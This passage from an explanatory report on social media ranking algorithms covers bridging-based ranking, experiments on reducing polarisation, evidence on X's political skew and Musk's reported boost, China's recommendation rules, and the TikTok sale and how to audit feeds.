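| Approvals from each group | Approval rates | Polis score (product) | Remesh score (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 18 | 60% and 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 and 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Remesh gives the higher rank to the comment that is equally popular in both groups, while Polis gives it to the comment with equal numbers of supporters from each group, because that produces the most pairs of supporters from opposite groups.

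Blair and colleagues mainly criticise both platforms for relying on a single division of the population. People who agree about party politics may disagree bitterly about housing or religion. The researchers propose measuring how much each pair of people who approve of a comment disagree in their votes on all the other comments. A comment scores well if its supporters normally vote differently from each other, whatever divides them.

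### The mathematics of Community Notes

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, the notes that X's users write to correct or add context to posts. X shows a note widely only if users who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Its method, matrix factorisation, finds the divide from the ratings themselves:

predicted rating = mean + user intercept + item intercept + (user factor × item factor)

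The mean is the average of all ratings. The user intercept is higher for people who rate everything generously. The two factors place the user and the item on a scale that represents the main disagreement among raters, so their product is positive when the user and item are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The item intercept is the item's remaining appeal, regardless of viewpoint.

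The software works from a mostly empty table of who rated what, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It finds the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, subject to a penalty on large numbers that is heavier for intercepts than for factors. It therefore accounts for high ratings by shared viewpoint where it can, and gives an item a high intercept only if people on both sides rate it well.

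Suppose 80 per cent of users have a factor of +1 and 20 per cent have −1, and that the mean and the user intercepts are zero.

| | Item intercept | Item factor | Rating by users at +1 | Rating by users at −1 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.58 |
| Item 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.46 |

Ranking by average rating would put item 1 first because the majority loves it. Bridging ranks by the item intercept instead, which puts item 2 first.

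If the two camps were the same size, the average ratings would equal the item intercepts, 0.1 and 0.4. Bridging therefore gives the 20 per cent as much influence as the 80 per cent. This protects a minority from a feed full of posts that attack it. It also lets a minority hold back a true and important post that its members dislike.

The model has only one factor, so it can represent only one divide, and Blair and colleagues' criticism of fixed groups applies here too. This kind of bridging also needs ratings. A platform can wait for ratings on a note, but it has to rank a post in a feed within minutes after it appears, when few people from either side have seen it.

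### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran the largest independent test of feeds designed to reduce polarisation. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. They tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election.

The platforms did not take part in the experiment. Participants installed a browser extension on their computers, and whenever they opened a feed, the extension sent the first batch of posts to the researchers' server, which reranked them without moving the ads. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them in their original order, so everyone waited equally long.

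The five rankers worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** reordered posts and comments by Jigsaw's scores for good traits.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the full formula, with its deductions for persuasion and toxicity.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California.
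- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value. A post's score was the lower of the two predictions, as on Remesh.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with different political leanings, up to 15 per cent of what a user saw.

The table shows the effects compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

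| Ranker | Polarisation | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
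| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The researchers had said in advance that they would judge the experiment by the combined effect of the five rankers, which was a 0.027 SD fall in polarisation. The estimated effects of all five were in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but only two were individually significant. The experiment was too small to show which ranker was best.

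The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, a change that just missed the usual level of statistical significance. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by roughly equal amounts.

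General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with opponents, or support for partisan violence. They also did not significantly affect knowledge of the news, even in the group that received extra news.

### Worse experiences and mixed effects on time

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, and news in an election season is often unpleasant. The decline was also concentrated among Democrats, who made up 62 per cent of the sample.

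Participants spent about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook in the monitored browser, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. The combined changes therefore amount to about 7 per cent less time on Facebook, 11 per cent less on Reddit and 11 per cent more on X. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary, says that the team doesn't know why X was different.

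The combined times are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw rankers together, so the other three rankers, which started about a month later, seem to have hardly influenced them. A simple average of all five gives a smaller rise on X (0.13 minutes) and a fall on Facebook (0.29 minutes). Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to bridging in its original sense, cut time on X by about a sixth and had the smallest effect on polarisation.

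That result is weak evidence against bridging, because Diverse Approval used a language model's predictions instead of real votes. The researchers did not systematically check whether Republicans and Democrats liked the posts they were predicted to like. Nobody in the experiment received a feed ranked by the Community Notes method.

### Who stayed and who paid

The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people, of whom 17,095 installed the extension. The sample consists of the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. Only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025, far fewer than the 12,000 or so the researchers had hoped for. Many of those who left may have been confused about when they would be paid.

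People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so the comparison is probably fair. It is less clear how far the results apply to other people, because those who stayed were willing to let researchers record their feeds for months and did at least 30 per cent of their social media browsing on a computer.

Google Jigsaw was one of eight funders, and some of its staff helped write the paper. It helped pay for the two rankers built on its own classifiers, and one of these was among the two rankers that significantly reduced polarisation. The researchers published their analysis plan beforehand, which limits how far anyone could have steered the results, and Add News did equally well without Jigsaw's classifiers.

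### Moving hostile posts down on X

Piccardi and colleagues had already used a browser extension to rerank feeds on X in July and August 2024. Their 1,256 participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, one group saw hostile posts much further down, another saw more of them near the top, and two control groups saw no change. *Science* published the results in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

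Hostile posts had made up about a tenth of what participants saw. People's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees compared with the control group when the software moved these posts down, and cooled by 2.5 degrees when it added more. The two changes were similar in size and opposite in direction, which strengthens the case that the posts caused them. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

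Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were also less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers measured warmth towards opponents only the day after the experiment, so they can't say whether the effect on warmth lasted longer.

The 1.5-degree change that Stray and colleagues report is in the gap in warmth towards the two parties, while the 2.1-degree change is in warmth towards the other party alone. Stray and colleagues describe the two results as similar, but if about half of their 1.5 degrees came from warmer feelings towards opponents, the comparable figure is nearer 0.75.

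The two studies also found opposite effects on time spent on X. The first version of Piccardi's paper reported no significant change in time, likes or reposts, although the figures for time and likes were lower. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the longer experiment, a ranker that also moved angry posts down increased time on X.

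The software moved hostile posts down without deleting any. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the study, told Northeastern University that the team wanted to be cautious because of concerns about censorship. But few people scroll far enough to see a post that has dropped several screens, so moving it down can hide it almost as well as deleting it.

### Turning down the loudest accounts on Bluesky

Researchers can also reduce hostility by giving a lower rank to posts from the people who produce most of it. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady's team did this on Bluesky, where anyone can build a feed. The team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to use one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them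 in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", moved down the accounts that post most often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The peer review file for Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) shows that *Nature* reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected their data. Reviewing the plan first makes it harder to choose outcomes after seeing which ones worked.

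After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80 per cent more moral outrage than the chronological one. Compared with the chronological feed, it also led people to think their network was more hostile to the other party. But it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

A research summary of the same paper reports results for a broader category of emotional, moralising and us-against-them posts. After the election, the engagement feed contained 23 per cent more of these posts than the chronological feed. The diversified feed contained 6 to 7 per cent fewer than the engagement feed, which would still be about 15 per cent more than the chronological feed. The diversified feed did not significantly reduce perceived animosity, but people enjoyed Bluesky more with it after the election than with the engagement feed.

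Both of the researchers' alternatives made people better at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. According to Northwestern, users of the engagement feed underestimated how much other people minded these posts, but according to the research summary, they overestimated it.

Brady told Kellogg Insight, in *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, that his team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". That describes the rule about frequent posters well, but the other two rules less well, because somebody has to decide which posts count as toxic or constructive. There is still a strong case for reducing the reach of a few accounts, since only 13.6 per cent of participants ever engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for three-quarters of that engagement.

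### When agreement and accuracy conflict

Bridging rewards agreement, but people can agree on something false. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) give the example of a society that has to predict how far the sea will rise and needs that prediction to be right.

Suppose two people estimate the chance of an event that later happens, one at 40 per cent and the other at 80. Their average is 60, which is 40 points too low. If a feed persuades both to say 50, they agree, but their average is now 50 points too low.

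Burton and colleagues tested a form of ranking that aims for accuracy. In 2023, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts, which argued for or against claims on six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that the researchers could check later, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs, saw three posts on each topic, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the three posts by one of five rules:

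- at random
- the most votes of any kind
- the most upvotes from the participant's own political side
- the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes, which is a simple form of bridging
- the most upvotes from the other side plus "no opinion" votes from the participant's own, which the researchers call intelligence-based ranking

The last rule looks for arguments that a person's own side has overlooked and the other side finds convincing.

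The third rule, which most resembles a personalised feed, produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs of the five. Participants still rated its posts as more insightful, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. This is another reason not to rely only on asking people whether a post was worth their time.

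Bridging increased agreement on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy on some, but neither was best on every topic. In *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes the effects as highly topic-specific. The researchers studied only three topics of each kind, so they could not say which sorts of topic benefit.

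The bridging rule was also crude. It used only the ratio of upvotes from the two sides, so a post with five upvotes from each side would rank above one with 120 from one side and 100 from the other. An item intercept or Remesh's minimum would rank the second post higher. People also reported their new beliefs immediately after reading, so the experiment measured their first reaction to three posts, not the effect of months of scrolling.

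### When the recommender learns from a good cause

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the new ranking. On a working platform, the recommender keeps learning from what people do, and it may learn something that defeats the purpose of the change.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which a large short-video platform tried to get people to bed by promoting videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18 per cent. Use remained higher for weeks after the promotion ended.

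The researchers think this happened because the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrities. Suppose it predicts that Anna has a 10 per cent chance of finishing a celebrity video, when the true figure is 40 per cent. It rarely shows her one, so it has little chance to correct the mistake. The campaign then puts several in her feed, and she watches them to the end. When the recommender next updates, it raises its prediction and begins to show her other celebrity videos. The higher prediction remains after the campaign ends.

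Luo and colleagues support this account by tracing which kinds of video the platform showed before and after the campaign. They also regard the change as a correction, because people ended up with videos that suited them better. But the campaign was meant to reduce late-night viewing, and, as Kleinberg's model showed, we can't tell from longer viewing whether people are better off.

Side effects can also be helpful. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* describes an experiment on Reddit in which moderators asked readers to check articles from outlets that were often inaccurate. The articles received lower vote scores, and Reddit's software moved them down far enough that most readers would no longer see the headlines. The researcher and the Reddit community had expected the extra comments to push the articles up the page.

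The difference lay in the signal each platform's software used. On Reddit, critical readers lowered the vote score used for ranking. On the video platform, the software treated watching a reminder to sleep as a sign of enjoying the video. A platform that wants to promote a good cause therefore has to check how people's responses will change its recommendations, and keep checking after the campaign ends.

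### Are the effects too small to matter?

A change of 0.027 SD is tiny. If polarisation scores follow a bell curve, a random person with one of the new feeds would be less polarised than a random person in the control group about 50.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the feeds had no effect. Other methods of reducing polarisation, such as a conversation with an opponent or a short video, change feeling thermometer scores by an average of 5.4 points.

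Stray and colleagues reply that those methods reach people once and their effects wear off, whereas a platform can change its ranking for everyone and keep the change in place. The gap between Americans' feelings about the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of that growth. The researchers give three reasons why a platform would achieve more than they did. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less polarised also share less polarising material, which would improve other people's feeds. And politicians, journalists and other creators would write differently if calmer posts reached more people.

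The point about phones is the strongest. If someone does half of their browsing on a computer and the effect is proportional to the share of browsing changed, changing all of it would double the effect to about 0.05 standard deviations, which is still small.

The evidence on sharing is mixed. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research in which less polarised users shared less polarising posts. But Brady's team changed what people saw for eight weeks without significantly changing what they posted or shared. The challenge's own summary goes further, calling the effects of a ranking change permanent and "potentially compounding". If the effects compounded, several months of treatment should have produced a much larger effect than Piccardi's one week, but it didn't. The two experiments used different rankers and measures, so this comparison is rough.

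Creators' incentives could matter most, but none of these experiments could measure them, because a few thousand participants are too small an audience for anyone to write for. Creators do respond to ranking. On X, for example, some write posts designed to attract replies. But they might respond to a text classifier by learning which phrases sound compassionate and adding them to the same attacks. A system that requires approval from real opponents is harder to fool, although organised groups could still use fake accounts to pose as the other side.

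It is also uncertain how much society gains when people feel slightly warmer towards their opponents. Political scientists disagree about whether affective polarisation weakens support for democracy, and the rankers did not change people's support for political violence.

A company may notice a fall in use more easily than a benefit to society. A 7 per cent fall in time spent on Facebook would alarm its managers, because a fall of half a per cent can be enough to reject a new feature. But the Jigsaw rankers sorted each batch of posts by tone alone, without using the platform's predictions about what each person would like. A platform could instead add a bridging score to its value model with a modest weight, and increase the weight until the loss of time outweighed the social gain. No public experiment has yet measured that trade-off.

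Several members of the challenge team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools for making such feeds on Bluesky and related apps. The project will show whether people choose these feeds when they are free to leave, but it can't easily show how the feeds change them, because people who pick a calmer feed probably already differed from everyone else.

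## What happens when a feed serves its owner's or a government's aims?

The researchers who tried to reduce polarisation published their goals and then measured whether their feeds met them. A platform's owner doesn't have to publish anything, and most users couldn't tell if the goal changed.

A user's feed may begin to favour one political party because that party's posts attract more replies, so a formula built for engagement ranks them higher. The owner may also have told engineers to raise certain accounts, or a government may require the platform to promote certain views. The user would see much the same posts in each case, but an engagement formula can favour a party without anyone having chosen a political goal.

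### A political effect of X's feed

The best evidence of such an effect comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. They ran the study without X's involvement, and 4,965 people completed it.

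About three-quarters of the participants had been using X's default algorithmic feed, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. About half of the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and about half of the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. The table gives the changes in percentage points, each compared with people who kept their original feed.

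| Outcome | Share among people who stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
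| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none from switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off did not produce a similar shift back, and the index instead moved 0.02 standard deviations in the same conservative direction. Neither change affected which party people supported or how polarised they were. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

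Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. Posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common, and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. The algorithmic feeds still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones (33 per cent against 17), because these users' chronological feeds already leaned liberal.

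### Why switching it off changed so little

Suppose Anna switches the algorithm on in July and it shows her posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of. She likes them and follows the activist. In September she switches the algorithm off, but the activist's posts stay in her feed because she still follows the account.

Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this in their data. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists by the end of the study. The researchers then worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on held 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.

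This may also explain an earlier result from Meta's platforms. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 election, they found no effect on political attitudes. Most of those users had spent years with the algorithm and had already followed accounts it had shown them.

The evidence for this explanation comes from few people, however. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of those who started with the chronological feed, and a difference of 3.7 percentage points in that group is about ten people. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm, perhaps because they care more about control. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but unmeasured differences could still explain it.

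### Why the effect doesn't show intent

The experiment compared X's whole ranking system with no ranking, so it can't isolate the effect of any political instruction from that of the rest of the formula. Much of the pattern is what an engagement objective would produce. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm promoted liberal activists about as much as conservative ones, showed more entertainment, and demoted both liberal and conservative news outlets.

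Suppose post A in the earlier value-model example came from an activist and post B from a news organisation. Post A ranked first because it was more likely to get a reply, so the formula would favour the activist's post without containing any political term. If conservative activists are slightly better than others at getting replies, the whole feed will tilt towards them. An engineer could produce the same order by secretly giving conservative posts a bonus.

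The timing also suggests that Elon Musk's ownership alone does not explain the feed's political skew. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Musk bought the platform. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) audited the feed during the 2022 midterm elections, just before Musk's major changes. It found that the algorithm affected the partisan skew of what people saw, but much less than the accounts they chose to follow. The 2023 experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

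The tilt may still have been deliberate, because an owner who learns that an engagement formula favours his own side can decide to leave it alone. Experiments on users would not reveal that decision.

### The reported boost for Musk's posts

The evidence for a deliberate override comes instead from people inside the company. In February 2023 Musk and President Joe Biden both tweeted support for the same Super Bowl team. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relied on interviews and internal documents, Musk flew back to the office that night, and his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it.

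Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had written code that applied only to Elon Musk's account. It let his tweets skip the usual quality filters, multiplied their scores by 1,000, and exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding a feed. Engineers called it a "power user multiplier".

A multiplier of that size makes the rest of the formula almost irrelevant. With a multiplier of 1,000, a tweet by Musk with an original score of only 0.0005 would rank above Post A, which scored 0.45 in the earlier example, even if Anna had never shown any interest in him.

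Musk called the report bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee. According to *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023), he said that a review of six months of his likes and views showed no abnormal boost, but acknowledged a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets. Platformer's reporters stood by their story. Such a bug could explain why people saw so many of Musk's replies, but not why they saw so few of anyone else's. Earlier that week, Musk had responded to the complaints by posting a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter".

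Nickels (2023), in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*, describes figures that a researcher at Queensland University of Technology collected through Twitter's data service. The figures appeared to support Platformer's account. The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues happened to take place in the same month. They counted how many more tweets each author had in the engagement-ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, and Musk came first by a wide margin. He was also among the most followed and most discussed people on the platform, so an ordinary engagement formula would have ranked him highly too. The count is therefore weaker evidence than the internal documents, but it makes Musk's claim that nothing unusual happened harder to accept.

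When Twitter published its code at the end of March, readers found a label that recorded whether a tweet's author was Musk. The company removed the label and said it had been used only for measurement.

### The jump in July 2024

Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared his posts with those of other prominent political accounts from January to late October, and found that engagement with Musk's posts rose sharply after that date. The last column of the table shows how much more Musk's figures rose than the others'.

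| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

Relative to the other accounts, Musk gained most in views, as we would expect if the feed had started showing his posts to people who were less keen on them. Likes per view rose by about 20 per cent for Musk and about 46 per cent for the others. Graham and Andrejevic describe his boost as particularly large in reposts and likes, but these rose by larger percentages than views for the other accounts too.

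Curiosity about Musk could also have raised his view counts without any change to the algorithm. He endorsed Trump on the day a gunman shot Trump at a rally, then became one of the campaign's largest donors and most visible supporters. The paper, which Gizmodo quotes, describes a "structural engagement shift" and suggests platform-level changes, but the timing alone can't show whether the code or the news was responsible, because both would have changed on the same weekend. Tech Policy Press called the findings preliminary. X did not reply to questions about them and had by then restricted the data that researchers could collect.

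Automated accounts avoid part of this problem, because they don't follow the news. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 of them on X in the weeks before the election and found that new accounts' default feeds leaned right. Several of the earlier studies it reviews found that X amplified right-leaning politicians and media, but others found that X showed partisans more centrist or more varied material than they would otherwise have seen. X can base a new account's feed on little except what is popular with other users, so a right-leaning feed may reflect who was most active on X that autumn.

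Owners can have commercial aims for a ranking as well as political ones. In 2023, Twitter used a multiplier to raise the scores of paying subscribers' posts, which helped to sell subscriptions whether or not readers preferred those posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the code X released in 2025 no longer applied this multiplier. The ranking model still received each author's paid status as an input, but the release didn't show whether that raised or lowered a post's score.

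### Goals that China sets by law

China's government set out its goals for feeds in the Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the provisions with three other agencies.

Article 6 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms requires companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", an official term for uplifting content that fits the Communist Party's line. Article 11 lists places where such content should be prominent, including home pages, popular searches, topic rankings and pop-up windows. Under Article 24, services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the regulator and submit a safety self-assessment.

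The same rules include protections that many critics of Western platforms have asked for. Article 8 prohibits algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Article 17 requires companies to give users an easy way to switch off recommendations or get ones that don't use personal characteristics, and to let them delete the interest tags attached to them. Anna could refuse profiling on a Chinese app and still find approved stories at the top of the home page, because their placement doesn't depend on her profile.

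In November 2024 the four agencies began a campaign to enforce and extend the rules. They told platforms to recommend more varied content to prevent "information cocoons", feeds that keep showing people more of the same. They also told platforms not to collect more personal data than recommendations need, and to explain how their lists of popular searches work.

The rules don't set a numerical weight for "positive energy". A company could add it to the value model with a weight, reserve places for it, or have editors choose the top stories, and Article 11 calls for some manual control. Reserving three of the first ten places would leave the engagement formula unchanged for the other seven. The goal is public in China, but users can't see how strongly a particular app promotes it. They also can't easily tell whether a feed was made more varied for their benefit or to include official news.

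These provisions apply to services in mainland China, such as ByteDance's app Douyin, but not to TikTok, which ByteDance built for other countries. American politicians feared that the Chinese government could still influence TikTok through its power over ByteDance.

### The sale of TikTok in the United States

In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. According to Fortune (2025), US officials had warned that Chinese authorities could manipulate the algorithm to shape what people saw, in ways that would be hard to detect. Officials also worried about the data TikTok held on Americans. When the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, it relied on the concern about data, not the feared manipulation.

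The evidence that TikTok's feed was manipulated was suggestive at best. In December 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, a group affiliated with Rutgers University, reported that hashtags on subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet and Tiananmen Square, were far rarer on TikTok than on Instagram, even allowing for the apps' different sizes. But hashtag counts depend on what people post as well as on what the feed promotes. Instagram is also older, so it had years of posts from before TikTok existed.

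ByteDance completed the deal in January 2026. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) explains that a new joint venture, controlled mostly by US investors, handles data security and content moderation. ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, with 19.9 per cent, and TikTok's existing US companies keep the advertising, marketing and shopping businesses. Oracle, the American software company that helped lead the purchase, stores US users' data. Gordon (2026) points out in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement closely resembles one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

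Built In reported that the joint venture would also copy TikTok's recommendation algorithm and retrain the copy only on American users' data. According to a company memo quoted by Fortune, the retraining was meant to "ensure the content feed is free from outside manipulation".

Retraining can only do part of that. Suppose someone had hidden a penalty for videos about Tibet in the value model:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) − 0.3 if the video is about Tibet

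Retraining on American data would change the probabilities, but the penalty would remain until somebody found and removed it. Retraining from scratch could, however, remove a bias that the old model had learned from its training data. The promise therefore depends on how well the new company inspects everything around the model, including the weights, filters and moderation rules.

ByteDance's remaining role makes that inspection more important. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis, ByteDance still owns the intellectual property behind the algorithm and licenses a copy to the joint venture. Some members of Congress have asked whether that leaves China with influence. FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, argues in *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026) that the deal gives ByteDance a way into the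 new operation. A licence doesn't by itself let ByteDance reorder anyone's feed, but if the joint venture depends on ByteDance for updates, its engineers will have to check each one.

The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026) reports that in August the White House allowed TikTok on official devices again, after the Justice Department concluded that the app now operates independently of ByteDance and has updated its algorithms. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Bytedance stories*, objected that the law banning TikTok from those devices was still in force and that ByteDance still owned a fifth of the company. He also wrote that Trump had in effect given control to some of his friends. Moving control from Beijing to American investors still leaves the owners able to change the feed's ranking weights as quietly as before.

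### What would more personal data add?

An owner with political aims might want to know which people a message would persuade. Suppose a message about a tax changes the minds of 5 per cent of people in a receptive fifth of the population and has no effect on anyone else. An advertiser who can afford to reach 200,000 people out of a million would change 2,000 minds by choosing people at random, or 10,000 by choosing the receptive ones.

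The owner of a feed doesn't have to buy each view. Showing the message to all million people would also change 10,000 minds, without using any personal data. The message would take up a million places in people's feeds instead of 200,000, so the feed would lose some engagement.

Data would matter more if the message put other people off. If it drove away 1 per cent of the remaining 800,000, the owner would lose 8,000 people and gain only 2,000 overall. An owner who knew which people to avoid could keep the whole gain of 10,000. Showing the message to fewer people would also make a journalist or researcher less likely to notice it.

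Experiments suggest that a little personal data is enough to get most of the benefit of targeting political messages. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues used machine learning to choose a policy advert for each person in a survey. When all the adverts were about the same policy, the targeted choice was on average about 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives they tested. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues, and choosing by more than one personal trait brought no further gain. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write messages tailored to people's demographic and political traits. These messages were persuasive, but no more so than those GPT-4 had written for a general audience.

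A platform can often guess a person's political leaning, the most useful trait, from their activity in its own app. Knowing that Anna bought a tent would add very little. Data from other services would help most with people who never engage with politics on the platform, including some of the undecided voters a campaign most wants to reach. But these experiments measured survey answers just after people had read one or a few messages, so they don't show what an owner could achieve by adjusting someone's feed for months, or with language models much newer than GPT-4.

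### Looking for a changed objective

Outsiders can compare what a feed shows before and after a suspected change. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) shows how to set up such a test. The study used fake accounts that appeared to be in the United States, with matching internet addresses, languages and time zones. A language model labelled each video's topic and stance and decided how the account's imaginary owner would react. Researchers with results from identical accounts before and after TikTok's sale could check whether any subjects had become more or less common.

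The news changes too, so detecting a change in the algorithm requires a comparison, which on X could be with the chronological feed. Suppose conservative posts make up 15 per cent of the chronological feed and 17 per cent of the algorithmic one in spring, and in autumn the shares are 20 and 27 per cent. The news could explain why both shares rose, but not why the gap grew from 2 points to 7. TikTok is harder to check this way, because people mostly watch videos from accounts they don't follow.

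To detect a change of 2 percentage points in a share of 17 per cent, researchers need a manageable number of posts, roughly 16 × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.02², or about 5,600 in each period. In practice they would need more, because posts in the same feed resemble each other.

A wider gap still wouldn't prove that anyone had changed the formula, because readers might have started replying more to conservative posts. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare posts with the same predicted chance of getting replies from the same people, but only the platform has those predictions. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, something other than predicted replies was raising them.

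Code can help fill the gap. Bekavac and Mayer started from the timeline that X's users see and traced each decision backwards through about 615,000 lines of code, checking at each step that the live product could reach it. The 2025 release still contained parts of the 2023 system, so without this check they would have counted 36 references to missing settings in code that no longer ran.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code that runs depends on something X had left out. X set all 30 ranking weights to zero in the release and stored the real values elsewhere. It has since published many weights, but their list also includes the ranking models and the instructions for Grok, the language model that labels posts.

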